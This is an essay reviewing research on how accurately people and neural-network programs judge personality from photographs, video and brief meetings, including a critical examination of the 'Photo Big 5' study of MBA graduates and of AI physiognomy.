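If people's errors are larger when they are more confident, extreme ratings may be enough to explain it. Suppose three women score 2, 3 and 4 on a trait, and a rater cannot tell them apart. If she gives each of them a 3, she misses by an average of 0.67 points. If she gives each a 5, she misses by an average of 2. She knows equally little in both cases, but people may well feel surer giving a 5 than a 3, and confidence would then rise with error. In *On the Genesis of Confidence*, Gill, Swann and Silvera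 (1998) tested whether a possible link between confidence and extreme beliefs accounted for their own results.

The main analysis is less open to this problem because it measures how closely ratings rise and fall with self-reports. Giving everyone a 5 produces large errors, but those ratings don't vary with self-reports. So the safer reading is that confidence was unrelated to accuracy, not that higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

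### Judges with more than a face to go on

Before these experiments, only Ames, Kammrath and colleagues (2010), in *Not so fast*, had directly tested whether people know when their impressions from photographs of faces are accurate. They too found no significant link between confidence and accuracy, but their sample was so small that they could have missed a useful degree of awareness.

The same researchers also ran two studies in which people watched one-minute videos of mock job interviews. These judges showed some awareness of how accurate their impressions were, an effect that was significant in one study and borderline in the other. Judges with moderate confidence were more accurate than judges with little. Across all three studies, the clearest pattern was that accuracy was comparatively low in the few cases where people reported no confidence at all. Otherwise, confidence depended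 largely on features of the judge or the judgment that were unrelated to accuracy.

Biesanz, Human and colleagues (2011), in *Do We Know When Our Impressions of Others Are Valid?*, ran two large round-robins in which participants met one another for three-minute conversations. Participants then described each other's personalities and said how accurate they thought each impression was. The researchers compared the impressions with reports from the person described and from that person's parents and peers. When participants thought they had read someone well, they generally had, though accuracy stopped rising at the very highest levels of confidence. Participants who were confident about everyone were no more accurate than the rest.

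The difference from the photograph experiments makes sense if people need noticeable evidence to know when their impressions are right. In a three-minute conversation, one person may talk without pause while another barely answers, so a listener can tell whether she has learned anything. Neutral photographs all offer about the same material, and people form impressions from them anyway. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different methods. Biesanz and colleagues used a richer criterion and examined how well judges captured what was distinctive about each person, while Jaeger and colleagues examined how well raters told people apart on a trait. Confident judges in the round-robins also saw their partners as more like people in general, which is a good guess about almost anyone.

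Both sets of results with richer material suggest that doubt about an impression is a better guide to its accuracy than certainty is. Someone who has just met a stranger might reasonably discard the impressions she is least sure of, but she has no reason to act more boldly on the ones she is surest of.

### Why impressions feel right

Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, showed people unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second and asked them to judge the faces on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. These judgments correlated highly with those of people who had no time limit. More viewing time did not significantly raise the correlations, but it did raise confidence. Between 100 and 500 milliseconds, judgments became more negative and people became surer of them. Between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, the judgments barely changed, but confidence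 in some of them kept rising.

Gill and colleagues argue that this kind of growth occurs because people feel confident when a judgment comes easily, and it comes easily when they have plenty of consistent information, whether or not the information is any good. In their first experiment, students watched an interview and predicted how the person had answered questions about their sexual history and abilities. Everyone saw the person for the same length of time, but the researchers silenced part of the sound for some students. Confidence was highest among students who heard everything and knew beforehand what they would be judging. Across several experiments, richer impressions raised confidence even when they did not improve accuracy.

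Information only has to seem relevant to have this effect. Gill and colleagues give the example of learning that a man enjoys mystery films, which feels like a clue to his intelligence but may not help in judging it. They did not study photographs, but a face is full of details that seem relevant. For example, a crease between the brows that comes from years of squinting would seem to support an impression of anxiety.

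People also tend to favour quick judgments. In *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* (2026), 401 people reported more confidence in their gut feelings about strangers than in judgments they had thought through. The researchers then asked 380 users of a quiz app to judge strangers from short video introductions, sometimes by instinct and sometimes after reflection. Across 21,739 judgments, accuracy was the same either way.

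Agreement with other people adds to the feeling of being right. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, asked general-knowledge questions and found that people were usually more confident when they were correct. But on questions that most people got wrong, those who gave the popular wrong answer were more confident than those who answered correctly. For instance, many people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the same familiar facts about Sydney come to everyone's mind. Koriat and Adiv (2015), in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, review evidence from several domains and conclude that confidence indicates how widely others share an answer, rather than whether it is true.

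People can agree about how someone looks and still be wrong about the person, whereas the popular answer to a general knowledge question is usually correct. In *How accurate are your first impressions?*, a blog post about their experiments, Jaeger and colleagues advise getting a second opinion on an impression based on looks. That opinion would have to come from someone who knows more about the person than their face, since averaging many raters' judgments of the same photographs did not make them accurate.

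Everyday life rarely corrects these errors. Todorov points out, in a programme from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, that someone who turns a person away on a first impression never finds out whether it was wrong. An employer who rejects an applicant for looking unreliable will not find out whether he would have been reliable. She can learn from her mistake only when she hires someone who looks reliable and isn't.

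### Self-fulfilling impressions

When people do stay in contact, their own behaviour can bring about what they expected. If a manager expects a new colleague to be unfriendly and keeps her distance, he may keep his distance too, and she will feel that she read him correctly. Research by Michael Slepian and Daniel Ames supports part of this account, finding that people tend to live up or down to what a counterpart expects of them, according to Columbia Business School. People may even be affected by expectations that others don't hold. Tsankova and Tair imagine a student who wrongly believes that her supervisor thinks she is incompetent, and who may start to come across that way as a result.

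The larger claim that years of such treatment change personality itself has much weaker support, because the studies of lookalikes found little sign of it. The two findings are compatible, since someone can behave coldly towards a person who expects coldness and still be warm with everyone else. In that case, the manager has mistaken the way her colleague responds to her for his general character.

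The video assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it scores a calm user as anxious and begins explaining every box on the tax form at length, and the user sighs and frowns. If the assistant uses those expressions to update its estimate, it will become more confident in the wrong score because of a reaction its own explanations caused.

### Confidence scores learned from raters

A program's confidence scores can also reflect agreement among raters. Suppose developers show photographs to raters, ask whether each person looks more anxious than average, and train a program to predict the answers. Its errors are smallest when its output for each kind of face matches the share of raters who say yes. An output of 90% then means that about nine in ten raters would say the person looks more anxious than average. A developer, or the assistant, could easily misread this as a 90% chance that the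 person is more anxious than average.

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 people, half of whom score above average on a neuroticism questionnaire. In it, the program has learned perfectly how the raters judge faces, but the faces contain only a little information about neuroticism.

| Program's output | People | Raters who say "anxious" | People above average on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
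| 90% | 200 | 90% | 104 (52%) |
| 70% | 300 | 70% | 153 (51%) |
| 30% | 300 | 30% | 147 (49%) |
| 10% | 200 | 10% | 96 (48%) |

If the developers test the program against new raters' judgments, its confidence appears perfectly calibrated. But it classifies only 51.4% of the 1,000 people correctly when judged against their questionnaires. If the assistant acted only on outputs of 90% or 10%, the program would still be right for just 52% of the people affected. Of the 200 people the program rates as 90% likely to be anxious, 96 are not above average in neuroticism, and they would get the extra reassurance anyway.

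Programs that predict a score rather than a yes or no can have the same fault if they treat close agreement among raters as a sign of certainty.

The second experiment by Jaeger and colleagues shows that raters can agree with one another without being accurate. For each pair of faces, they compared the share of raters who picked a given person as the more extraverted with whether that person actually was. The correlation was .06 and not statistically significant. A program that predicted those shares perfectly would therefore have been no better a guide to extraversion than the raters were. Training the program on questionnaire scores instead would at least tie its confidence to the trait, but with evidence as weak as in these photographs, a well-calibrated program would give almost everyone a probability close to 50%.

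## Judgments made from video and from meeting someone

A conversational system has much more information than the raters in the photograph experiments did. A ten-minute video call gives it the user's speech, facial movements, and reactions to questions or delays. Someone defending such a system could accept that people can learn almost nothing about personality from a neutral photograph, and still expect a call to reveal a good deal.

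People judge strangers' personalities somewhat more accurately after talking to them. But the improvement varies by trait, and much of it may come from speech rather than from the face.

### Four steps from a trait to a judgment

Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model helps predict which traits a call is likely to reveal. Its four steps are relevance, availability, detection and utilisation (Funder, 2012, *Accurate Personality Judgment*). *From photograph to face-to-face* (Satchell, 2019) illustrates them with a neat hairstyle as a possible sign of conscientiousness.

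- *Relevance*: neat hair is a useful cue only if people with neat hair tend to be more conscientious.
- *Availability*: a hat can hide the hair, and so can cropping the picture.
- *Detection*: a distracted judge may look straight at the hair and not register it.
- *Utilisation*: someone who believes that people with that hairstyle are unreliable will see the cue perfectly well and draw the wrong conclusion.

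Every step has to succeed, so one weak step limits the result. As a rough illustration, if each of the four steps has a strength between 0 and 1, the result is the product of the four strengths. If relevance is .20 and the other steps are .90 each, the result is about .15. A perfect camera, perfect attention and perfect interpretation would raise it only to .20, while doubling the relevance would raise it to .29.

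Connelly and Ones describe two properties that affect how easily a trait gets through these steps. One is visibility, or how much the trait shows in behaviour rather than in private thoughts and feelings. Extraversion is highly visible, while emotional stability and openness are not. The other is how strongly people approve or disapprove of the trait, because people may hide behaviour that would count against them. Agreeableness is the clearest case, though Connelly and Ones suspect it is hard to judge mainly because judges tend to rate how much they like someone.

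### Extraversion and neuroticism on a video call

Suppose a customer spends ten minutes on a video call asking a travel company to change a booking. The call is a social occasion, so an extravert may talk more, speak louder, make jokes, and ask how the agent's day is going. The camera and microphone transmit nearly all of this, and even an inattentive agent would notice it. The agent is most likely to make a mistake at the last step, inferring personality from the behavior, because some people talk a lot only because their booking is complicated.

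A customer high in neuroticism may sound like anyone else on the call, yet lie awake that night worrying about the booking. Connelly and Ones point out that people don't usually tell a new acquaintance about their worries and self-doubt. Some physical signs of nerves, such as a tapping foot, are out of the frame. The agent may notice a frown, but it could come from worry, glare on the screen, or annoyance with the company. Each step is weaker than for extraversion, and the first is probably the weakest, because an ordinary call gives worriers little to react to.

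*Accurate judgments of neuroticism at zero acquaintance: A question of relevance* (Hirschmüller et al., 2015) addresses this problem. If a system told users that their booking had disappeared, worriers and calm people might well react differently. The system could therefore learn more about users' neuroticism by putting them under stress, but doing so would conflict with the aim of reassuring them.

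Even extraversion may show less when people talk to software, because they have less reason to charm it or to fill a silence. Experiments with human strangers may therefore somewhat overstate how accurately an automated assistant could judge personality.

### What sound and movement add

Researchers have to separate the face from the voice and the words to find out what it contributes. In *Trait inferences*, Borkenau and Liebler (1992) compared strangers' judgments from film with sound, silent film and still images. Extraversion was among the easier traits to judge, as it usually is, and openness was difficult.

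Connelly and Ones pooled many studies of this kind. The table gives the average correlation between two strangers' ratings of the same person, made from the same type of material. This correlation measures agreement, so it shows what strangers respond to, whether or not they are right.

| What the strangers had | Emotional stability | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Still image | .25 | .30 |
| Silent behaviour | .13 | .30 |
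| Voice only | .32 | .45 |
| Sound and picture, natural behaviour | .32 | .50 |
| Text or online chat | .09 | .23 |

Strangers agreed no more when they watched silent video than when they saw a still image. They agreed less about emotional stability, although the still-image figure comes from only 371 people and is imprecise. Sound made more difference than movement. Strangers who only heard a voice agreed about emotional stability as much as those who also had a picture, and nearly as much about extraversion. Connelly and Ones link this to Scherer's older work on the loud voices of extraverts and the shaky voices of neurotic people.

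Accuracy apparently doesn't follow the same pattern. Strangers' accuracy depended surprisingly little on what they had seen or heard, and for emotional stability it varied no more across 33 samples than chance would produce. Hearing a shaky voice seems to make people agree more about who is nervous without making them much better at identifying who actually is.

These comparisons can't rule out small differences between media, and few of them isolate the face from the rest of the body. But they don't support the idea that watching a face move reveals much more than a still picture does.

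### Predictions from a few seconds of film

Research on short excerpts of behaviour, or "thin slices", is generally seen as more encouraging. It became popular with a meta-analysis by Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), which pooled studies in clinical and social psychology where people predicted outcomes after observing behaviour for a few minutes at most. Longer observations did not lead to significantly better predictions, and it made no significant difference whether people had seen a face, seen a body or heard speech.

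In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) showed strangers silent clips of college teachers, each under 30 seconds long. The strangers' combined ratings of the teachers' manner predicted students' end-of-semester evaluations. In a second study, similar ratings predicted how a principal rated high-school teachers.

This result is impressive, but student evaluations are themselves impressions, formed by people who have spent a semester watching the same manner that the strangers saw for a few seconds. A lively teacher may win over both groups, but neither group's opinion measures whether the teacher is calm or conscientious. The finding suggests that brief silent film can predict how an audience will respond to someone, which is much more useful for hiring a lecturer than for deciding whether a customer needs reassurance.

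Later work also qualifies the claim that clip length doesn't matter. Carney and colleagues (2007) found that judgments from five-second excerpts were significantly less accurate than judgments from longer ones. Murphy and colleagues (2014) conclude that thin slices clearly carry valid information, but concede that accuracy may not be far above chance, especially with the briefest clips.

### From a photograph to a first meeting

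Satchell made the most direct comparison of judgments from a photograph and from a meeting. His analysis covers 97 pairs of students who did not know each other. He photographed each student with a neutral expression and gave them a Big Five questionnaire. Each student then saw their partner's photograph and guessed the partner's scores. Next, each pair spent up to five minutes together in a room, doing as they liked, and then guessed again. Most pairs stood and talked, though one stayed silent.

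The table shows how the guesses correlated with the partners' own questionnaire scores.

| Trait | From the photograph | After meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .01 | .27 |
| Extraversion | .11 | .22 |
| Openness | .07 | .17 |
| Agreeableness | −.11 | .07 |
| Conscientiousness | .00 | .05 |

The result for neuroticism is the best evidence in favour of the video assistant. Guesses based on the photograph were worthless, but after five minutes together the students would have put about 59% of pairs of people in the right order for neuroticism. This rise was statistically significant, unlike the rise for extraversion. Satchell still describes accuracy after meeting as "generally poor".

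The .27 may not be reliable. Satchell also asked the students to rate, in ordinary language, how anxious their partner was. These ratings correlated with neuroticism at .13 from the photograph and .19 after meeting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The .27 has a margin of error of about ±.14, and it is far above the .08 that Connelly and Ones found for strangers in general. People may judge better when they take part in a conversation than when they watch one, because they can ask questions and follow up on the answers, or the higher figure may be due to chance.

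Everyone also saw the photograph first, so it could have influenced how the students treated each other when they met. The meeting raised ratings of friendliness by more than half a standard deviation, but the ratings were still inaccurate, correlating at only .06 with self-reported agreeableness.

Satchell's recordings give some idea of where the accuracy came from. Thirteen trained coders rated 76 kinds of behaviour in the videos, and Satchell reduced these ratings to three summary scores, for engaging behaviour (such as talking, laughing, smiling and asking questions), insecure behaviour and dominant behaviour. Insecure behaviour was almost unrelated to self-reported neuroticism (.04). Engaging behaviour was slightly less common among people high in neuroticism (−.10) and more common among extraverts (.20).

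In the lens model, each behaviour score's contribution to the students' accuracy is its correlation with the trait multiplied by its correlation with the students' guesses. Together, the three scores account for about .06 of the .22 for extraversion and about .02 of the .27 for neuroticism. Even an ideal weighting of the three scores would have correlated with neuroticism at only about .11. The scores leave out more than half of the variation in what the coders recorded, so they may omit some useful behaviour. Satchell concludes that the coding probably missed whatever the students were relying on.

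It may have missed what people said. If a student mentions that she has barely slept because of an exam, her partner learns something about her neuroticism that counting smiles would not reveal. An assistant could read the same remark in a transcript, without a camera. The experiment cannot show whether the words made the difference, because the students got the face, voice, words and movements together.

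Personality judgments become more accurate with further contact. Satchell summarises an experiment by Brown and Bernieri (2017), who followed small groups of students for ten weeks. Before talking, the students judged only each other's extraversion and openness with any accuracy. After a five-minute conversation, their judgments of all five traits improved. They improved again after ten weeks of shared activities, and were notably accurate for extraversion and agreeableness.

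### Why time together is not enough

A system that a user talks to every day may never judge the user's personality as well as friends do, because Connelly and Ones's figures suggest that accuracy depends on the kind of contact. The table gives the average match between one person's ratings and the self-report, for more types of relationship than the strangers, friends and relatives compared earlier.

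| Who gives the rating | Emotional stability | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | .08 | .22 |
| Work colleague | .14 | .24 |
| Incidental acquaintance, such as a classmate | .17 | .34 |
| Someone who shares the person's home | .32 | .38 |
| Friend | .33 | .40 |
| Parent | .34 | .36 |
| Spouse | .43 | .50 |

The colleagues had typically known the person for about two and a half years, but were little better than strangers at judging emotional stability. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight samples of colleagues. People who shared a home with the person did much better after a median of seven months. Connelly and Ones conclude that closeness matters more than the amount of contact, since people show a spouse or friend worries that they hide from colleagues.

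Kurtz and Sherker (2003) studied student roommates who had not met before moving in together. After two weeks, their judgments of each other were about as good as those of colleagues for most traits, and by the fifteenth week they were close to those of friends or family. How well the roommates got on did not affect accuracy. Seeing someone in private, at all hours, may partly substitute for being close to them. An assistant that someone uses only for help with forms is in a position more like a colleague's.

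Connelly and Ones also estimated how accurate judgments would be without individual raters' quirks and random error in the questionnaires. For emotional stability, the estimate was .22 for strangers and .80 for family members; for extraversion, it was .43 and .83. They interpret these figures as the accuracy judges would reach if they noticed and interpreted every available cue perfectly. On that reading, strangers judge emotional stability poorly mainly because they lack information, which skill at reading faces would not supply.

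That interpretation overstates the limit on machines. Removing individual quirks leaves the errors that all strangers share and doesn't account for cues they all overlook. In Dong and Xie's study of video clips, for instance, image retouching was related to neuroticism, but the student observers hardly used it. A program could in principle exceed .22 by finding such cues, but whether algorithms trained on video do so is an empirical question.

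### A trait or a bad afternoon

Funder defines personality traits as patterns of thought, emotion and behaviour that are relatively consistent over time and across situations. Tiredness, irritation and fright are states. They can change within the hour, and even calm people experience them.

Murphy and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies in which people recognised typical expressions of emotion about as well in less than a second as when they had considerably longer. Judgments can go wrong when a judge treats the expression as a sign of character. Thoresen and colleagues (2012), who studied impressions of walkers shown only as moving points of light, note that emotions and other short-lived cues often drive judgments of personality, so a tired customer may come across as unstable.

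Telling a trait from a temporary state requires seeing a person on more than one occasion. In *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence* (2004), Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues filmed 600 people in 15 episodes. Impressions of the same person's traits from different episodes correlated at an average of .43. Impressions based on more episodes agreed better with the reports of people who knew the person well, but agreement improved little after six episodes.

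The formula for averaging raters' judgments also applies to episodes, if the differences between episodes have nothing to do with the trait, and it shows why each added episode helps less. Suppose an impression from one episode correlates with a trait at .20, and impressions from any two episodes correlate at .43. Averaging six episodes would raise the correlation with the trait to .28, and averaging fifteen would raise it to .29. More episodes could not raise it much past .30. Six is therefore a reasonable minimum for separating someone's usual manner from a momentary one.

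Six excerpts from the same call would not be enough, however, because a bad afternoon would affect all of them. In an invented example, 40% of the variation in how anxious people look reflects their usual appearance, 20% the day, and 40% the moment. The average of six excerpts from one day would then have a reliability of .60, and even unlimited excerpts from that day could not raise it above .67. Averaging one excerpt from each of six days would raise it to .80.

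Nervousness on camera is harder to deal with because it recurs. A woman who dislikes being filmed may look tense on every call and be relaxed everywhere else. Her tension is consistent over time, so averaging across calls will not remove it, but a trait must also be consistent across situations. Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues filmed people doing different things, while an assistant sees its users doing much the same thing each time. It could judge her anxious on six calls on six different days and be right only about how she behaves on calls.

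## Algorithms trained to predict personality from photographs

Strangers rely on some useless cues and overlook some informative ones, so a program trained on thousands of people's photographs and questionnaire answers might judge personality from photographs better than strangers do.

### From a photograph to five scores

A neural network is a program that uses a large set of adjustable weights to turn one list of numbers into another. To train one for this task, researchers feed in a photograph as numbers, compare the output with the person's questionnaire scores, and change the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. Because a large network can memorise the faces it was trained on, researchers judge it only by its predictions for people left out of the training.

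The best-known example, *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020), used 31,367 photographs of 12,447 volunteers who had described their own personalities. The researchers trained a recognition network on about two million pictures from the internet to describe a face in 128 numbers that change little between photographs of the same person but differ between people. A second network predicts the Big Five scores from those numbers alone. The researchers trained separate versions of it for men and women on 90% of the volunteers and tested them on the remaining 505 men and 740 women.

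The table shows how the predictions correlated with self-reports and how consistent they were. Consistency is the share of variation in predicted scores that comes from differences between people rather than between photographs of the same person.

| Trait | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Consistency, men | Consistency, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .36 | .34 | .85 | .82 |
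| Neuroticism | .21 | .28 | .80 | .85 |
| Agreeableness | .21 | .24 | .83 | .81 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .27 | .83 | .79 |
| Openness | .19 | .14 | .86 | .88 |

The network's predictions correlated .24 on average with people's personality scores, enough to rank two people correctly on a trait about 58% of the time. It also did better than human strangers, whose average correlation for neuroticism is only .08. All ten of the network's correlations were clearly above zero among more than 1,200 people it had never seen, so luck can't explain them. Luck is a bigger risk in smaller studies, and an article from McGill University points out that anyone who tests 18 personality factors on two small sets of photographs will find a couple of correlations by chance.

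Consistency of .80 or more is less impressive than it looks beside human ratings, which vary about as much between pictures of one person as between people. Kachur and colleagues had trained the recognition network to give nearly the same 128 numbers for every picture of the same person, so almost any score calculated from those numbers would be consistent, even a meaningless one. Some volunteers may also have taken all their pictures in one sitting, in the same room and with the same phone.

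The size of the errors also matters for a system that acts on one person's score. The network's predictions missed by an average of 0.89 to 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the trait and sex. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone would miss by only about 0.80. The network looks worse than that because the researchers calculated the errors after spreading its predictions as widely as the real scores. If they had pulled the predictions back towards the average, as a best guess requires, a correlation of .24 would give an average miss of about 0.77, which is only about 0.03 better than guessing without the photograph.

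### Cues other than the shape of the face

Kachur and colleagues recruited Russian-speaking adults through advertisements on social networks, offering a free personality report instead of payment. Of the 25,202 people who completed the questionnaire and sent photographs, the researchers dropped about 6,400 for incomplete or careless answers. They dropped about as many again because their photographs showed turned heads, obvious expressions or celebrities, or were edited or low in resolution. These exclusions are sensible for research, but they removed about half the people, and a system in everyday use would have to handle such answers and photographs too.

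The volunteers took or chose their own pictures. The researchers asked for a neutral face, good lighting and no makeup, then converted the pictures to greyscale and cropped them to the face. The pictures could still differ in angle, slight expression, hairstyle and any makeup people wore despite the instructions. Kachur and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these cues from the structure of the face, and suggest treating such photographs as "complex behavioural acts".

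Facial structure alone may predict personality less well than photographs do. Kachur and colleagues cite earlier results from Hu's group, who used three-dimensional scans taken under controlled conditions. Those predictions correlated with men's self-reports at between .11 and .21, but the average correlation for women was zero. Hu's group had only 834 participants, which may have been too few for their method to detect whatever relationship exists.

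Age could also explain some of the network's accuracy. The volunteers ranged from 18 to 60, a face shows roughly how old someone is, and older adults tend to describe themselves as more conscientious. Suppose age correlated with conscientiousness at .25 and the network's estimate of age correlated with real age at .90. The network would then reach a correlation of about .22 with conscientiousness (.25 × .90) by detecting only age. Kachur and colleagues do not report how well age alone predicts the scores, though that comparison would have been easy to make.

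The predicted scores also correlated with one another more strongly than the questionnaire scores did. Among women, the correlation between conscientiousness and neuroticism was −.51 in the questionnaires and −.77 in the scores predicted from photographs, so when the network scored a woman as neurotic, it usually scored her as disorganised too. The researchers suggest that differences in picture quality could produce this pattern, since a poor picture might make several scores less favourable at once.

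Some of the researchers worked for companies, Artificial Intelligence LLC in Moscow and BestFitMe in London. The team proposed commercial uses, such as recommending products and personalising how computers interact with people, though they also wrote that such scores can hardly replace ordinary personality tests. A commercial interest doesn't make the correlations wrong, and anyone can recalculate them from the test scores the team published. But the volunteers had not agreed to the release of their photographs, so outsiders can't check which cues the network used.

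### The width of the face

Researchers looking for a simple measurement that links fixed facial structure to character have focused mostly on the facial width-to-height ratio, the distance between the cheekbones divided by the distance from the upper lip to the brow. Several teams had reported that broad-faced men were more aggressive or more likely to cheat. Kosinski (2017) looked at ten landmark results and found that half came from samples smaller than 25, and that the average sample size across all ten was 40.

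He then tested the ratio on Facebook users who had taken personality tests through an app and shared their profile pictures. In his first study, of 1,692 people, two assistants measured each face by hand and software measured it again. The two methods agreed well (.86). The hand measurements were significantly related to only one Big Five trait, extraversion, and only in women (−.08). That link was no longer significant after he adjusted for age.

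In the second study, Kosinski measured the ratio with software alone in 137,163 people and compared it with their scores on 55 scales, including intelligence, impulsiveness, sense of fairness and the Big Five. He found no substantial link with any scale. Correlations with the Big Five were no larger than .08, and together the five traits accounted for 0.5% of the variation in the ratio among men and 1% among women. Broad-faced people described themselves as slightly more agreeable, contrary to what the earlier studies would suggest.

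Kosinski says that other features of the face might still be linked to psychological traits. A network can combine many features at once, so a null result for one ratio doesn't refute Kachur and colleagues. But it weakens their reasons for expecting a link, which include the same small studies of face width.

### Photo scores and the careers of MBA graduates

In economics, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) have since used the algorithm to score the LinkedIn pictures of 96,000 people with MBA degrees. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that these scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predict people's pay, job changes, promotion and the rank of their business school.

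Most of the published detail comes from a March 2025 draft of the same paper by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025). Kachur's team gave them access to an updated version of the algorithm, trained on 128,453 people. The algorithm could score about 110,000 of the 146,326 graduates with profile pictures. The researchers kept the 70,593 men and 26,316 women whose first job after the degree was in the United States. They had no questionnaire scores for this sample.

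To express the size of an effect, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts an outcome, such as pay, from the five photo scores. They then compared people in the top and bottom fifths of the predicted outcome. A "desirable" personality in this study therefore means whichever mix of scores predicts the highest outcome. The full set of controls covers graduation year, race, age, attractiveness as rated by software, and features of the photograph such as blur, glasses, expression, lighting and signs of editing. It also covers the school attended, except when the outcome is school rank.

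| Gap between top and bottom fifths | Men, minimal controls | Men, full controls | Women, minimal controls | Women, full controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of business school | 2.2 places | 2.6 places | 10.1 places | 6.6 places |
| Pay in first job after the MBA | 8.4% | 4.3% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| Growth in pay by year five | 4.4% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Time with first employer | not reported | 0.9 years | not reported | 1.5 years |

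The effects on job changes are the largest, since people stayed with their first employer for four to four and a half years on average. Men and women whom the algorithm scored as agreeable stayed longer, and those it scored as extraverted left sooner. People with high extraversion scores also had higher starting pay.

The pay figures are not observed earnings but estimates by Revelio Labs, a data company, based on job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The photo scores therefore predict getting the kind of job that pays well, but they can't show that one of two people in the same post earned more than the other. The result for growth in women's pay may be due to chance. Comparing the people an equation ranks highest with those it ranks lowest gives a positive gap even when the scores are useless, and the reported margins of error imply that chance alone would produce a gap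 of 2% to 3%.

Guenzel and colleagues compare the 4.3% gap in men's pay with the gap between White and Black graduates, which is 3.5% for men under the same controls. The 4.3% gap is between the top and bottom fifths of the sample, so the comparison makes the effect sound large. With no controls, the photo scores account for 0.1% of the variation in men's school rank and 1.2% in women's. The researchers reply that careers are hard to predict from anything, and that employers use school rank even though it also explains little of the variation in pay. This is a reasonable defence of the scores as predictors, but the researchers say they do not advocate using them in hiring.

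### Why predicting pay does not show what the scores measure

A program that measured only how well groomed a face looks, judging by the haircut, skin and beard, would reproduce most of the evidence for the Photo Big 5 without measuring personality. People from wealthy families would probably score higher, and they are also more likely to reach a top business school and a well-paid job, so the scores would predict school rank and pay. The scores would also be fairly stable from one picture to the next and only weakly related to exam marks. They might even correlate slightly with conscientiousness questionnaires, because orderly people take more trouble over their appearance.

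Guenzel and colleagues answer part of this objection. Besides using the controls, they ran the algorithm on laboratory photographs of 65 people posing with neutral and happy faces, and found that scores varied less than a third as much between photographs of the same person as between people. For 273 graduates, they also compared the LinkedIn picture with a business school directory picture taken an average of eight years earlier. Graduates who scored one point higher on the directory picture scored 0.57 to 0.69 points higher on the LinkedIn picture, on average. They also argue that the photo scores relate to careers much as questionnaire scores do in earlier research, with higher conscientiousness linked to better schools and higher extraversion to better pay.

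The evidence on stability makes it less likely that a smile or a badly lit picture explains the results. But grooming, class and ancestry can also be stable for eight years, and the algorithm starts from numbers designed to stay the same for each person. The researchers also report slopes of .93 to .96 when they force the fitted line through zero. These slopes are almost no evidence of stability, because scores that average .5 and vary as little as these would give a slope of about .94 even if each pair of pictures showed two unrelated people.

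The researchers also had grades and admission test scores for a smaller group from leading programmes. Controlling for these left the pay gap almost unchanged, at 22% for men and about 16% for women, so the photo scores are probably not a proxy for academic ability. Both gaps are unreliable, particularly the women's, which is based on 217 people and five traits, none of which was statistically significant on its own.

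The pay gap shrank as the researchers added controls, which is more worrying. For men, it was 10.9% after controlling for race and graduation year, and 4.6% after also controlling for attractiveness and the features of the photograph. More than half the gap therefore overlapped with things software could measure in the picture. The software measures them imperfectly, so some of their influence probably remains in the 4.6%, and the researchers had no measure of family background.

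An unmeasured feature weakly correlated with both photo scores and pay could explain the remaining 4.3% gap. The top and bottom fifths of a bell curve lie about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, and pay has a standard deviation of about .52 on the researchers' logarithmic scale, judging from the spread of the pay figures. The gap therefore corresponds to a correlation of about .03 between photo scores and pay (.043 ÷ 2.8 ÷ .52). A feature that correlated with each at .17 would be enough to produce that correlation, since .17 × .17 is about .03. That feature could be personality or family wealth.

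Many of the pictures must be newer than the school places and first jobs they "predict", because the researchers collected the data in 2023 for people who had graduated as early as 2000. Career success may therefore have changed how people look in their photos, since a good salary can pay for a better photographer and a better dentist. Employers also see applicants' faces, so if recruiters favour a certain look, a program that detects it will predict who gets the good jobs, whatever those people's personalities. Recruiters who hire salespeople for looking like salespeople would also produce the main new result in the 2026 paper, that graduates move into occupations that value their photo-scored traits and earn more when the two match.

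Guenzel and Kogan would count some of this as a real link between face and personality. One mechanism they considered, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, is that the way people present themselves in photographs can reflect their traits. In the lens model, a tidy haircut is as valid a cue as a jawline if it goes with conscientiousness. But a haircut depends on money as well as character, and people can change it, which fits poorly with the 2025 draft's description of the features behind the scores as "immutable—or at least difficult to alter".

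### The critics' case

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* compared the study to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the skull. In Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), an economist was impressed by the study but said that, because it used machine learning, he could not explain in simple terms what the five traits are.

Andrews, Smart and Birhane made a fuller argument against the method before the MBA study, in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024). They include Kachur and colleagues in what they see as a revival of physiognomy. They accept that such programs find real patterns, which can hold for new people, but object to what researchers infer from them. Data always contain patterns, some from the world and some from how researchers collected the data, and any one pattern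 could have several causes. Researchers have to rule out the rival causes before they can say what a score measures, and Andrews and colleagues find that none of the studies they examined did so.

One program reportedly sorted faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" with 89.5% accuracy. Its makers had gathered the pictures from the web, where image searches for autistic people return mostly pictures of people with Down syndrome or other chromosomal disorders, and searches for criminals return mugshots. The program could reach high accuracy by recognising chromosomal disorders and police photography, without detecting autism or criminality.

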